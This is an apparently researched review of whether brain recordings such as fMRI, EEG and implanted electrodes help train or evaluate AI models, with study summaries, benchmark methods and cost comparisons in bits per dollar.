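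The claim that brain-tuning improves "semantic understanding" also depends on what the tasks measure. One of the two tasks with the largest gains is detecting phonemes, which are units of sound. The other is sorting sentences from a collection of recorded speech into three groups, which the collection's makers chose to cover dialects and combinations of sounds. Understanding commands such as "wake me up at eight o'clock" is a better test of meaning, and Moussa and colleagues found smaller gains there.

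Another reason for caution is that brain-tuning helped larger models less with the same amount of recordings. The three speech models had about 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. A brain-tuned HuBERT came close to the performance of an ordinary version with 320 million parameters. That is impressive for 6.4 hours of scanning, but a developer who needs that performance can download the larger version.

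*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used about three times as much data per person, with 17.8 to 19.7 hours of fMRI from each of three listeners. It trained about 166,000 added weights and left the original speech model's 68 million weights unchanged. Brain-tuning one model took about two hours on a single graphics processor, far less time than the scanning.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model to predict the internal activity of LLaMA, a language model with 33 billion parameters, as it processed the transcripts. They compared how well the two copies predicted new brain recordings. The brain-tuned copy improved on the original by 12.5% and the LLaMA-tuned copy by 11.1%, so training without brain recordings produced almost nine-tenths of the improvement.

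Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the difference of 1.4 percentage points reflects relevant meaning in the brain recordings that LLaMA's activity lacks. However, the comparison favours the copy trained on fMRI, because it scores both copies on predicting fMRI. The difference could come from features that help only to predict blood flow. A second test gives some support to this explanation. It measured how well each copy's internal activity predicted the meaning of the word being spoken, using a standard list of 300 numbers that summarises how each word is used in text. By the final layer tested, the two copies did equally well. The study didn't test either copy on practical speech tasks, so it doesn't show whether the extra 1.4 points are useful.

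Two of its other findings would help in planning a larger project. A model tuned on one listener also predicted the other two listeners' brains at least 7% better than the original model did, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of one brain. The choice of brain region also affects what the model learns. Training on the whole cortex strengthened the model's representation of meaning and weakened its representation of sound, because voxels that respond to meaning greatly outnumber those in the auditory cortex. Training on the auditory cortex alone improved the representation of sound in the model's middle layers.

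In 2025, Maëlle Freteault and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in hours per person. They trained SoundNet, a small network for recognising sounds, on fMRI recordings of six people as each watched about 36 hours of the television comedy *Friends*. The tuned networks predicted brain responses to an unseen season better than before. They also improved on a standard set of listening tasks, mainly those with few labelled examples. Recordings plausibly help most on such tasks, but so do additional labels, so these are the tasks on which comparing the two at equal cost would be most informative.

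### Moral judgements

Most of this work concerns pictures and speech, for which behavioural data are plentiful. Mineault and colleagues thought recordings might be more valuable for targets that are hard to label, such as moral judgement, and one small team has tried using them for that. The team took fMRI recordings from an older study in which people read about harmful, impure or harmless acts and rated how moral each act was from 1 to 4. It trained four language models to predict this brain activity and also trained them on the common-sense morality part of ETHICS, a large set of questions with agreed answers.

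The models did no better on ETHICS than copies trained on ETHICS alone. Across about 450 training runs, the largest gain was 2.5%, for one model, and it was within the margin of error.

This null result is limited evidence about moral judgement because the first stage of brain-tuning failed. After training on the scans, the models predicted brain activity no better than before, so they can't have learned much about morality from the scans. The failure could have come from the noise in the scans, the small amount of data, or the way the team reduced each brain image to 1,024 numbers and predicted them all from a single point in the language model.

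The team hoped to test whether the scans added anything to the participants' own moral ratings, but didn't get as far as running the comparison. It would have needed no new data, because the ratings were in the same dataset. Anyone who tries again should probably start with this comparison.

### Feedback decoded from EEG

In the experiments described so far, the model learned to imitate brain activity. Recordings can also provide feedback on a model's output. Kim and colleagues, for example, used error signals from brain recordings to train a simulated robot arm. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) applied the idea to a language model, replacing people's stated preferences with preferences decoded from EEG.

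Harada and Oseki tried to make GPT-2, an older language model, write more positive film reviews. The brain recordings came from an existing dataset in which 12 people read 400 sentences from reviews while researchers tracked their EEG and eye movements. Harada and Oseki first trained a decoder, based on the language model Llama 3, to give the more positive sentence a higher score in pairs with known labels. The decoder received the text of each sentence and the EEG for each word. It then scored pairs that it hadn't seen in training, and Harada and Oseki used the results to adjust GPT-2 so that the higher-scoring sentence in each pair became more likely.

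The decoder's accuracy at picking the more positive sentence shows what the EEG contributed:

| Information given to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

Adding EEG removed about a sixth of the decoder's errors. This result measures added information more directly than most brain-tuning studies do, but it measures only what EEG adds to the text and includes no data on the reader's behaviour.

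Harada and Oseki trained GPT-2 on the same 506 pairs three times, once each with people's ratings, the EEG decoder's judgements and the text-only decoder's judgements. Another AI system then judged which version wrote the more positive reviews. The researchers describe the EEG version as comparable to the others or slightly better. EEG feedback therefore had no clear advantage over people's ratings or the text-only decoder, which needs no human reader once it has been trained.

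Decoded preferences save people less labelling work than the paper suggests. The decoder needed labelled pairs before it could work. The readers also had to decide whether each sentence was positive or negative, so they were already making the judgement that a rater makes. A rater has to read the sentence anyway, so using EEG saves only a button press and requires wearing an electrode cap.

The same dataset included eye movements, which would have been an obvious behavioural control. People may look longer at a strongly negative word, and the researchers used the time readers spent looking at each word to decide which stretch of EEG belonged to it. Some of the EEG's apparent contribution could therefore have come from gaze. A decoder given text and gaze would have tested this, but Harada and Oseki compared the EEG only with noise and with text alone.

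Asking people also works well for film reviews, since most readers can say at once whether a sentence is positive. That makes the reviews a sensible place to check that the method runs. EEG would have more chance to improve on ordinary feedback in a task where raters mislead researchers or can't put their reaction into words, but such a task would also bring back the calibration problem.

### Brain2Model

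Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025) report perhaps the most striking improvement in accuracy, in *Brain2Model Transfer*. They used implanted electrodes to record 371 neurons in six epilepsy patients playing a memory game. On each step, a patient saw one of three pictures and had to accept it if it was the current target and reject it otherwise. The target alternated between two of the pictures, switching after each correct acceptance.

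The researchers trained a small neural network to play the same game, using a weighted sum of a task loss (weight 1 − α) and a brain loss (weight α). The brain loss was low when the network's internal activity on a step resembled the patient's brain activity on that step more than the patient's brain activity on other steps. With α at 0.02, the network got 98.7% of new steps right, compared with 96.7% without the recordings, which is about 60% fewer mistakes. The researchers tried ten values of α and highlighted the best, which makes the benefit look a little larger than a user should expect, but the network learned faster with the recordings at every value.

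The game follows a simple rule, so a computer can generate unlimited examples with correct answers. The researchers generated 26,000 steps to test the network but trained it on only 6,800, to match what the patients had seen. Anyone who wanted a network that plays this game well would naturally try training it on more generated steps, which are easy to produce. The experiment is better evidence about tasks where examples are scarce and no rule can generate them, but the researchers would still have to show that the method works on such a task.

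Aquino and colleagues also tested the method with scalp EEG. Nine people drove a car through a virtual city while the researchers recorded from 64 electrodes. The AI model compressed pictures of streets into 64 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them, while the brain loss pushed these numbers towards the 64 voltages recorded as a driver saw each frame. The error in the rebuilt pictures fell from 0.080 to between 0.071 and 0.074 for seven of the ten values of α. The researchers left out 5 of the 110 runs because training became unstable and never recovered.

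A regularising effect seems quite plausible, because it is hard to see what the voltage on someone's scalp at one instant could teach a model about drawing streets. Aquino and colleagues included a control that replaced the brain data with random noise, and the noise did worse than the real recordings in both experiments. But the noise had none of the structure of real EEG, in which neighbouring electrodes record similar voltages that change smoothly over time. Federer and colleagues had found that random data with realistic structure can help a model even though it describes nothing the animal saw. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that structured noise may explain part of their gain, and they propose shuffled or synthetic recordings as a better control.

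### The missing comparison at equal cost

The table lists the studies by the behavioural data with which they compared their recordings. None included a behavioural control of equal cost.

| Study | Recordings used for training | Closest behavioural comparison | Behavioural control of equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | fMRI, 6.4 hours per person | Language models given the text | No, the text costs far less |
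| Vattikonda and colleagues | fMRI, 18–20 hours per person | A language model given the text | No, the text costs far less |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG from 12 readers | Ratings of the same 506 pairs | No, equal numbers of pairs |
| Moral judgement | fMRI from an older study | Training on ETHICS alone | No |
| Gokce and colleagues | Six datasets from people and macaques | The original model, trained on labels | No |
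| Aquino and colleagues | Single neurons, and EEG | The same network without recordings | No |
| Freteault and colleagues | fMRI, about 36 hours per person | The original network | No |
| Li, Federer and Dapello, with colleagues | Neurons in mice and monkeys | Classifiers trained on labels alone | No |

So these studies can't show whether recordings were better or worse value for money than behavioural data. The two speech studies come closest because they compared recordings with a cheaper source, which provided either most of the recordings' benefit or slightly more than the recordings did. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* also gives theoretical reasons to expect small gains.

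Most of these researchers had little reason to run the comparison. Many reused recordings that other scientists had collected to study the brain, so the data cost them almost nothing and even a small gain may justify a few hours of computing. The comparison matters to anyone considering paying for new recordings to improve an AI system.

The experiment would not be expensive. At Banville and colleagues' estimate of $1,000 an hour, 6.4 hours of scanning costs about $6,400, which would also pay online workers for more than 400 hours at $15 an hour. The workers could listen to the same podcast stories and judge which passages are closest in meaning. Researchers could then train one copy of a speech model on the judgements, one on the existing scans, one on both and one on twice as many judgements, and test all four on the same speech tasks. If the copy trained on both did better than the one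 trained on twice as many judgements, the scans would have been a better use of the money than more judgements.

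## Do brain recordings help to evaluate AI models?

Brain recordings that barely improve a model when used for training may still be useful for testing it, and researchers can test every later model on the same recordings. Whether the test is worth running depends on the team's goal, which may be to measure how closely a model works like a brain, predict how the model will behave on new inputs, or find abilities that current benchmarks miss.

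Brain recordings are direct evidence only of how closely a model works like a brain. Using them to predict a model's behaviour also requires evidence that models with brain-like internal activity behave differently from other models on new inputs. Finding abilities that a model lacks requires tasks on which it can succeed or fail.

### How researchers compute a neural benchmark

Brain-Score is a public set of benchmarks that compare vision models with recordings and behaviour from primates. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) used it to test more than 600 models. The benchmark for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), from which Dapello and colleagues also recorded, uses data from 168 electrodes and 2,560 images. The score is neural predictivity divided by the noise ceiling. Researchers fit the linear mapping on 90% of the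 images, test it on the other 10%, and repeat this ten times.

A model's score depends on the mapping as well as the model. Gokce and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose steadily each time they multiplied the amount of recordings used to fit the mapping, and that this raised scores more than larger models or brain-tuning did. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if researchers fit both mappings in the same way and on the same amount of data.

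Behavioural benchmarks compare answers instead of internal activity. In the benchmark Gokce and Schrimpf used, a simple classifier uses the model's activity to name the objects in 240 images. The score is the correlation between the classifier's pattern of confusions and that of primates. A model scores well if it mixes up the same objects as primates do, even if its overall accuracy is different.

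A stricter test compares errors image by image. Suppose a model and a person each name 80% of the images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this amount:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two are in fact both right or both wrong on 84% of the images, kappa is 0.5. Online workers can supply the human answers, so this test can be run without a brain scanner.

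### The NeuroAI Turing test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers should compare internal activity as well as behaviour, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires the model's internal activity to resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's activity resembles another's.

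Researchers first choose a measure of distance, M, between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. They then calculate two groups of numbers:

brain-to-brain distances: M(brain i, brain j) for every pair of individuals

model-to-brain distances: M(model, brain i) for every individual

The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two groups and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Each choice of M gives a different test, and Feather and colleagues recommend using several.

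This standard is usually lower than the noise ceiling, because a brain's own repeated responses predict its responses better than another individual's brain does. If a model reaches 48% of the noise ceiling and another monkey's brain reaches 53%, the model predicts the responses about 90% as well as the other monkey's brain does.

Some models nearly meet this standard. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain level for macaque IT, mouse visual cortex and human fMRI responses to natural images. Models fall well short in hearing, language and a frontal region of the monkey brain during a task that requires predicting how objects will move.

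A pass can mean little when the dataset is small. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, there are only three brain-to-brain distances and three model-to-brain distances. The rank-sum test, which Feather and colleagues suggest as one option, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10 with so few distances. No model could therefore fail this part at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result would depend entirely on comparing the average distances. Feather and colleagues accept that small or noisy datasets can make the test too lenient, and recommend collecting better ones.

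The test makes sense for scientists who build models of the brain. Its relevance to AI developers is less clear, because the argument that behaviour is not enough supports looking inside the model, which a developer can do without comparing it with a brain. A developer who suspects that a model recognises cows by the grass behind them can remove the grass, or switch off parts of the model and see what changes. Brain recordings are necessary only for finding out whether people do the task in the same way.

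A model can also fail the test by outperforming humans. Feather and colleagues note that researchers don't generally consider models with superhuman abilities brain-like, since people could easily tell their behaviour from a human's. The test therefore measures how closely a model resembles humans, and developers need other tests to find out how capable or reliable it is.

### Neural and behavioural scores come apart

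If models that behaved more like people also predicted brains better, either test could stand in for the other. Gokce and Schrimpf found that this holds only up to a point. They trained their models from scratch with different designs, sizes and amounts of data, and fitted curves to the results. With C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves are

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

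neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

On these curves, raising the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations increases the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54, but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The neural score never passes 0.48. The behavioural score approaches a perfect 1, but halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

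Behavioural scores rose along with accuracy at naming objects. Neural scores depended less on accuracy, since some convolutional networks scored well before training, when they couldn't recognise anything. Training without labels produced the same plateau. Gokce and colleagues have since found a plateau in all eight datasets they examined, which include fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings from people.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested how well 135 existing vision models predicted recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. Up to a point, models that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the recordings better, but among recent ones higher accuracy went with worse predictions. A model that correctly named 84.9% of ImageNet photographs predicted the neurons' responses no better than one that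 correctly named 74.3%. The researchers found the same trade-off in three datasets from Brain-Score.

The recordings also pointed to a possible reason. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but at many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of an image made the neurons respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the units that best matched them in the most accurate models often responded to the background.

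Linsley and colleagues then trained six models on ImageNet together with click maps, which mark the parts of each image that people found important. These models predicted the neurons better than any of the others and kept their accuracy. The recordings had therefore revealed a fault that training with behavioural data largely fixed. Developers could also have found this fault by directly comparing the click maps with the parts of the image on which a model relies.

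Language models show a similar separation. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025) followed eight models through training. Over roughly the first 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), models that predicted text better and behaved more like people also predicted brain activity better. Later in training, up to about 300 billion tokens, the link with word prediction weakened and the link with behaviour was no longer significant. By then, the models predicted the next word better than people do.

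Researchers disagree about what the plateau in vision means. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger models of the current kind won't become better models of the visual system, and suggest new designs or training on recordings. Feather and colleagues think the standard benchmarks can measure little further improvement, because models already predict one monkey's IT almost as well as another monkey's brain does. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of ceiling, the score that models are compared against. Another monkey's brain may set too low a ceiling, because predictions from it use only a few hundred recorded neurons, while predictions from a model can use thousands of units. The dispute hardly matters to a developer choosing between two current models, since both readings imply that these neural scores no longer separate them well.

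### Can a neural score identify the right model?

Nobody knows the correct model of a brain, so researchers can't check directly whether the highest-scoring model is the right one. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) avoided this problem by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 of its units as if they were neurons, and scored six candidate networks on how well each predicted the units' activity. One candidate had the same design as the recorded network but had usually started training from different random weights. The recordings had no noise, so conditions were far better than in any real experiment.

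The right design usually scored highest, but a wrong design came first for several layers in three of the target networks. One of these targets only passes information forwards, yet the best match for some of its layers was a network with feedback loops. A neuroscientist with these scores would have wrongly concluded that the "brain" contained feedback.

The method was even worse at identifying a network's broad design. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks, which process neighbouring parts of an image together, with 14 transformers, which can relate any part to any other. For many layers, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to show which kind the target was. A second method, which compares patterns of similarity without fitting a mapping, ranked the right design first in the six-network test, though sometimes only narrowly.

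Very different networks predicted real monkey recordings nearly equally well. AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. If a model with the right design would score no higher than this, further gains on the benchmark can't show that a model is closer to that design.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found a similar result in a simulated zebrafish brain. An automated search produced models that predicted the simulated neurons extremely well on familiar kinds of stimuli but failed on unfamiliar ones, because they had learned statistical shortcuts instead of the circuit. Giving the search information about the wiring fixed this. Neural benchmarks that test models on a randomly held-out tenth of a set of similar images can't detect such shortcuts.

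### Simple confounds in language studies

An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best, and on one dataset it reached the noise ceiling. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the recordings. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner. The earlier study had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so the mapping could be trained on some sentences of a passage and tested on the others. This could inflate the test score, because brain activity drifts slowly and two scans taken close together look alike whatever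 the person is reading.

To measure how much the drift contributed, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no language in it. It gives each passage its own code and neighbouring sentences within a passage similar codes. With shuffled sentences, this baseline predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

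The remedy is to hold back whole passages for testing. The baseline then necessarily scores zero, while GPT2-XL still predicts some of the activity. Switching from shuffled sentences to held-back passages also changes which layers of GPT2-XL match the brain best, from the early and late layers to the middle ones.

The 2021 study also found that untrained language models, whose weights are random, predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which suggested that their design is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues showed that two facts about each sentence, its length and its position in the passage, predicted brain activity at least as well as an untrained GPT2-XL. Adding the untrained model to these two facts did not improve the predictions.

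*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to all three datasets and more than 40 models. The apparent advantage of models like GPT2-XL, which read only from left to right, disappeared. One original finding held: models that take context into account predicted brain activity better than lists that give each word a single fixed meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they are not criticising the whole field, since many studies already hold back continuous stretches of text for testing and control for simple features.

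Even a sound score does not show why a model predicts brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If this were because both models and brains predict upcoming words, the match should be best in the layers where a measure of each word's unexpectedness peaks, but it was not. The paper suggests that the scores may mostly reflect stable correspondences in word meaning, which a model could share with a brain without processing language in the same way.

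### More informative neural tests

Some of these problems come from the choice of stimuli. If two models predict almost the same response to every ordinary photograph, using more ordinary photographs won't distinguish them. Researchers can search for images on which the models' predictions differ most and record responses only to those. For example, Han and colleagues suggest changing one part of an image and checking whether the response to a distant part changes, to distinguish a network that combines distant parts of an image from one that processes each area separately.

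This also makes better use of scanner time, because each image can rule out a model. It works for behaviour as well. When two models name an image differently, an online worker can say in a few seconds which name is right. Recordings are needed only for models that give the same answers to everything but differ internally.

Another improvement is to report what a model predicts as well as how much, because two models with the same brain score may predict different aspects of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) treat the response to an image as a point in a space with one axis for each voxel. Using fMRI from eight people who saw the same 515 images repeatedly, they looked for directions in this space along which a person's responses were reproducible. Three directions carried 88.6% of the weight on average.

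For each direction u, they then measured how far a model's predictions recover it:

recovery = ‖Qᵀu‖²

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together span every response pattern the mapping from the model can produce. Recovery is 1 if the predictions fully contain the direction and 0 if they miss it entirely. A direction 45 degrees from the closest pattern the model can predict would score 0.5. Replacing the model with another person's brain gives a human standard for each direction. Predictions from other people's brains recovered 96% of the leading direction and 87% of the leading ten, weighted by how reproducible they were.

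In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted brain activity about equally well but recovered different directions. On the ordinary score, they would have seemed equally brain-like. The study covers only early and intermediate visual areas, and its method still relies on linear mappings, so it may not resolve the doubts about identifying a model's design.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a test that uses several brain regions at once. Each region resembles some of its neighbours more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A model that truly matches a region should show the same pattern, but even top-ranked models often don't. According to the paper, ordinary scores may be enough for a model used to predict responses, but a model used to support a claim about how vision works should meet the stricter standard.

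For language, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) sets out what evidence each kind of claim requires. If a model predicts brain activity better than a baseline of simple features does, it contains useful information about the brain's response. To claim that the model and the brain share a particular computation, researchers should remove the corresponding quantity from the model and check that its predictions of brain activity get worse in the expected way.

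### Would a brain score predict behaviour?

These improvements make neural benchmarks better at measuring resemblance to a brain, but a developer usually cares more about what a model will do with inputs unlike those in its tests. Brain scores could help predict this if models that use the same features as people also fail in the same situations. The macaque experiment by Dapello and colleagues provides some support, since training on recordings made models more robust and their errors more like those of humans.

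A direct test would measure how much the brain score improves predictions of a model's future behaviour beyond what cheaper measurements allow. Researchers could take several hundred vision models and measure how accurately each one classifies ordinary photographs and how well its errors match people's. They could then try to predict how well each model handles something new, such as pencil sketches, first from the two behavioural measures alone and then with the brain score added. Gokce and Schrimpf have released their 600 models and testing code, so this would require little more than computing time.

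The plateau suggests a small gain among large models. If nearly all of them have similar brain scores, the scores can't explain why some handle sketches well and others don't. A measure that separates models better, such as Nakamura and colleagues' recovery of each direction, might give a different result.

### Gaps in the laboratories' benchmarks

The remaining purpose is to find abilities that nobody is testing. Mineault and colleagues surveyed the 37 benchmarks that appeared in the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked GPT-5.2 to label the mental functions that each benchmark tests. They then sorted the benchmarks into the same three tiers as in their survey of brain datasets, classifying each by the one of its functions that AI has mastered least.

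Almost all the benchmarks fell into the middle tier, which includes planning, logical reasoning and working memory. Two clear exceptions reached the bottom tier: ARC-AGI-2, which requires a model to work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which requires cooperation with a customer who needs support. The researchers conclude that the abilities they call cognitive dark matter are hardly measured by the companies, so weaknesses in these abilities often go unnoticed.

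The survey is a useful warning, but its numbers are approximate. Mineault and colleagues repeated the labelling 50 times, which tests GPT-5.2's consistency but not its accuracy. Companies may also run many tests that they don't publish in launch documents. The bottom tier includes touch and the automatic control of the body, which a chatbot does not need.

More importantly, both exceptions are behavioural tests. Most of the evidence that Mineault and colleagues give for the weaknesses is also behavioural, such as models overestimating their own abilities or repeating a failed strategy. A developer could use the table to design tests for some of the neglected abilities without brain recordings.

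| Ability | Behavioural test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Ask how likely each answer is to be right | Answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time |
| Cognitive flexibility | Change a game's rules without warning | The model soon drops its old strategy |
| Lifelong learning | Teach a new skill, then retest old ones | The model gains the new skill and keeps the others |
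| Social reasoning | Pair the model with someone who has a false belief | The model notices and corrects the misunderstanding |
| Emotional intelligence | Have it reply to people in distress | The people find the replies helpful, then and a week later |

These abilities may be hard to see in internet text, but a test can create situations that require them. The test only needs to show whether the model can do the task, not how people do it. The gaps in the survey therefore seem to reflect mostly a shortage of good tests.

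Emotional intelligence is the hardest of these to score, because the people who judge the replies may be polite, or may like flattery that does them no good. Recording the judges' brain responses might add something to their ratings, but the calibration problem would apply here too. Asking the judges again a week later is a cheaper check.

Recordings might also help in designing a test. A puzzle meant to require flexible thinking may have a shortcut, and brain activity could suggest whether people who solve it are changing strategy. But inferring a mental process from an active brain region is unreliable. It is simpler to check, as psychologists do, whether people who do well on the new puzzle also do well on established tests of flexibility.

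## How much information does a dollar buy from each source?

Mineault and colleagues proposed that brain recordings could be worth collecting if they provide more bits per dollar than behavioural data. Checking this requires knowing how much information each source provides per hour and how much that hour costs.

### Information transfer rate

The first number comes from work on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a computer through brain activity. Researchers compare these devices by their information transfer rate, the number of bits per second that the decoder conveys. If a decoder picks one of N equally likely options and is right with probability P, each pick conveys

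bits per pick = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect decoder would convey, and the other two subtract the uncertainty left by the actual decoder's errors. Dividing the result by the seconds per pick gives the rate.

A more accurate decoder can have a lower transfer rate. Suppose a decoder has to tell which of 100 images a person is looking at, and it is right half the time. It conveys about 2.3 bits per image, compared with 6.6 for a perfect decoder. At one image every four seconds, its rate is 0.6 bits per second. Showing each image twice might raise the accuracy to 70% and the information to 3.8 bits per image, but each image would then take eight seconds, so the rate would fall to 0.5 bits per second.

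The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over all the other options, which is rarely true of real decoders. If the 100 images came in ten groups of similar images and the decoder always got the group right, the same 50% accuracy would convey 4.1 bits. The formula also assumes that every option is equally likely. Once someone has spelled "quee", the next letter is almost certainly an n, so decoding it conveys almost no information.

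### Rates for brains and for behaviour

In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues collected the best rates they could find for each recording method. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Looking at one of several flickering targets | 16.86 |
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 13.33 |
| Implanted electrodes | Moving a cursor | 8.00 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
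| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| MEG | Looking at one of several flickering targets | 4.53 |
| fMRI | Identifying a picture | 3.24 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 |
| fNIRS | Telling three mental states apart | 0.078 |

EEG ranks at the top, even though the skull badly blurs its signal, because the decoder only has to recognise a rhythm. Each target on the screen flickers at its own rate, and the visual cortex responds at the rate of the target the person is watching. Mineault and colleagues consider such results less relevant to training AI, and an eye tracker could also identify the target. The free-spelling figure is a better guide to what scalp EEG conveys when decoding depends less on what the screen displays, although that system also used GPT-2 to guess the words.

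For comparison, the roadmap cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that a wide range of human behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits per second. It also cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech, averaged over many languages. Since speaking is behaviour, both figures can be right only if they count information differently. The count for speech depends heavily on how predictable the words are. If each letter conveys about one bit given its context, a common estimate for English, talking at 150 words a minute conveys only 12 or 13 bits per second.

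Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts the information needed to coordinate the joints much higher, at 465 bits per second. This figure includes the details of a movement as well as the decision behind it. Even if the figure is right, it isn't a reason to prefer implants, because cameras and motion sensors can record how a person moves. It suggests that people's decisions contain at most 10 bits per second and that their behaviour, recorded in enough detail, contains more.

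Speech decoding from implants exceeds the 10-bit figure, and fMRI comes within a factor of two of it. A more recent typing implant falls slightly below it. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes results from two people, and 110 characters a minute is at most 8.7 bits per second, which assumes that all 26 letters and the space are equally likely. The roadmap also mentions a preprint on a thin sheet of electrodes that let researchers decode visual stimuli at 45 bits per second, but nobody had yet used the device in people.

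The fMRI figure of 6.95 needs more caution than the others. It comes from *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which used fMRI of three people listening to podcast stories. The paper measures information by ranking the true passage against a large set of distractors, using a model's estimate of how probable the recorded brain activity would be if the person had heard each passage. If the true passage ranks eighth among 1,024 candidates, the recording has supplied 7 bits, because choosing among all 1,024 takes 10 bits and choosing among the top eight would still take 3.

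Antonello and colleagues apply this measure to a working decoder and to an idealised one, which replaces the encoding model's predictions with the listener's own average response to nine other playings of the same story. The roadmap doesn't state which version its figure describes, so 6.95 is best treated as the most that fMRI might deliver.

### From seconds to dollars

Banville and colleagues estimated the cost of an hour of recording from prices that laboratories and companies publish, taking the midpoint where a provider charged different customers different rates. Their estimates are $263 for EEG, $550 for MEG, $935 for fMRI on a common 3-tesla scanner and $1,093 for fMRI on a stronger 7-tesla one (tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength). They warn that these figures are rough. The EEG price comes from American companies, the MEG price from one European research centre and the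 fMRI prices from one American hospital, so some of the differences may reflect the provider rather than the recording method.

At 6.95 bits per second, an hour of fMRI yields about 25,000 bits, or 27 per dollar. The next table shows the same calculation for other sources. The worker's wage of $15 an hour is an assumption, and a wage of $30 would halve the bits per dollar based on it.

| Source | Task | Bits per second | Price per hour | Bits per dollar |
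|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Anything at the 10-bit ceiling | 10 | $15 | 2,400 |
| Worker | Typing steadily at 40 words a minute | 3.3 | $15 | 800 |
| EEG | Looking at a flickering target | 16.86 | $263 | 231 |
| MEG | Looking at a flickering target | 4.53 | $550 | 30 |
| 3-tesla fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 | $935 | 27 |
| Worker | One yes/no choice every ten seconds | 0.1 | $15 | 24 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 | $263 | 18 |

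A worker at the 10-bit ceiling delivers about 90 times as much information per dollar as the scanner. Scanning would have to cost around $10 an hour to match that. But the same worker delivers slightly less per dollar than the scanner when answering one yes/no question every ten seconds. That row also counts a full bit for every answer, which favours the worker. If 90% of the answers are right, each is worth 0.53 bits and the figure drops to 13 bits per dollar.

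So the ranking depends almost entirely on the task. The scanner has the advantage in the last comparison because the task is badly designed. A person reads or thinks for ten seconds, and the computer records only one bit. For far less than the price of a scan, a developer can ask for a sentence of explanation, use a slider, or record the response time. The bits in the table also carry information about different things. For example, 25,000 bits about which podcast a listener heard are of little use to someone who wants to know whether an answer is polite.

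Developers already pay for information they need even when they get very few bits per dollar. Suppose a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes a minute to decide whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe. The answer costs $2.50 and carries at most one bit, so the developer gets at most 0.4 bits per dollar, well below anything in the table. The developer may still find it good value because few other people can give the answer. Brain recordings could be worth buying at an equally poor rate if their information is just as hard to get elsewhere.

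Labels from an AI model are at the other extreme. If a model charged a tenth of a cent for each yes/no answer, a dollar would buy 1,000 answers. If the target is what people think and the model agrees with them 90% of the time, the first answer to each question provides 0.53 bits, so a dollar buys about 530 bits. Asking the model the same question again adds little, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. Cheap AI labels therefore compete more with routine human labelling than with recordings, which would have to supply something the model hasn't already learned from people.

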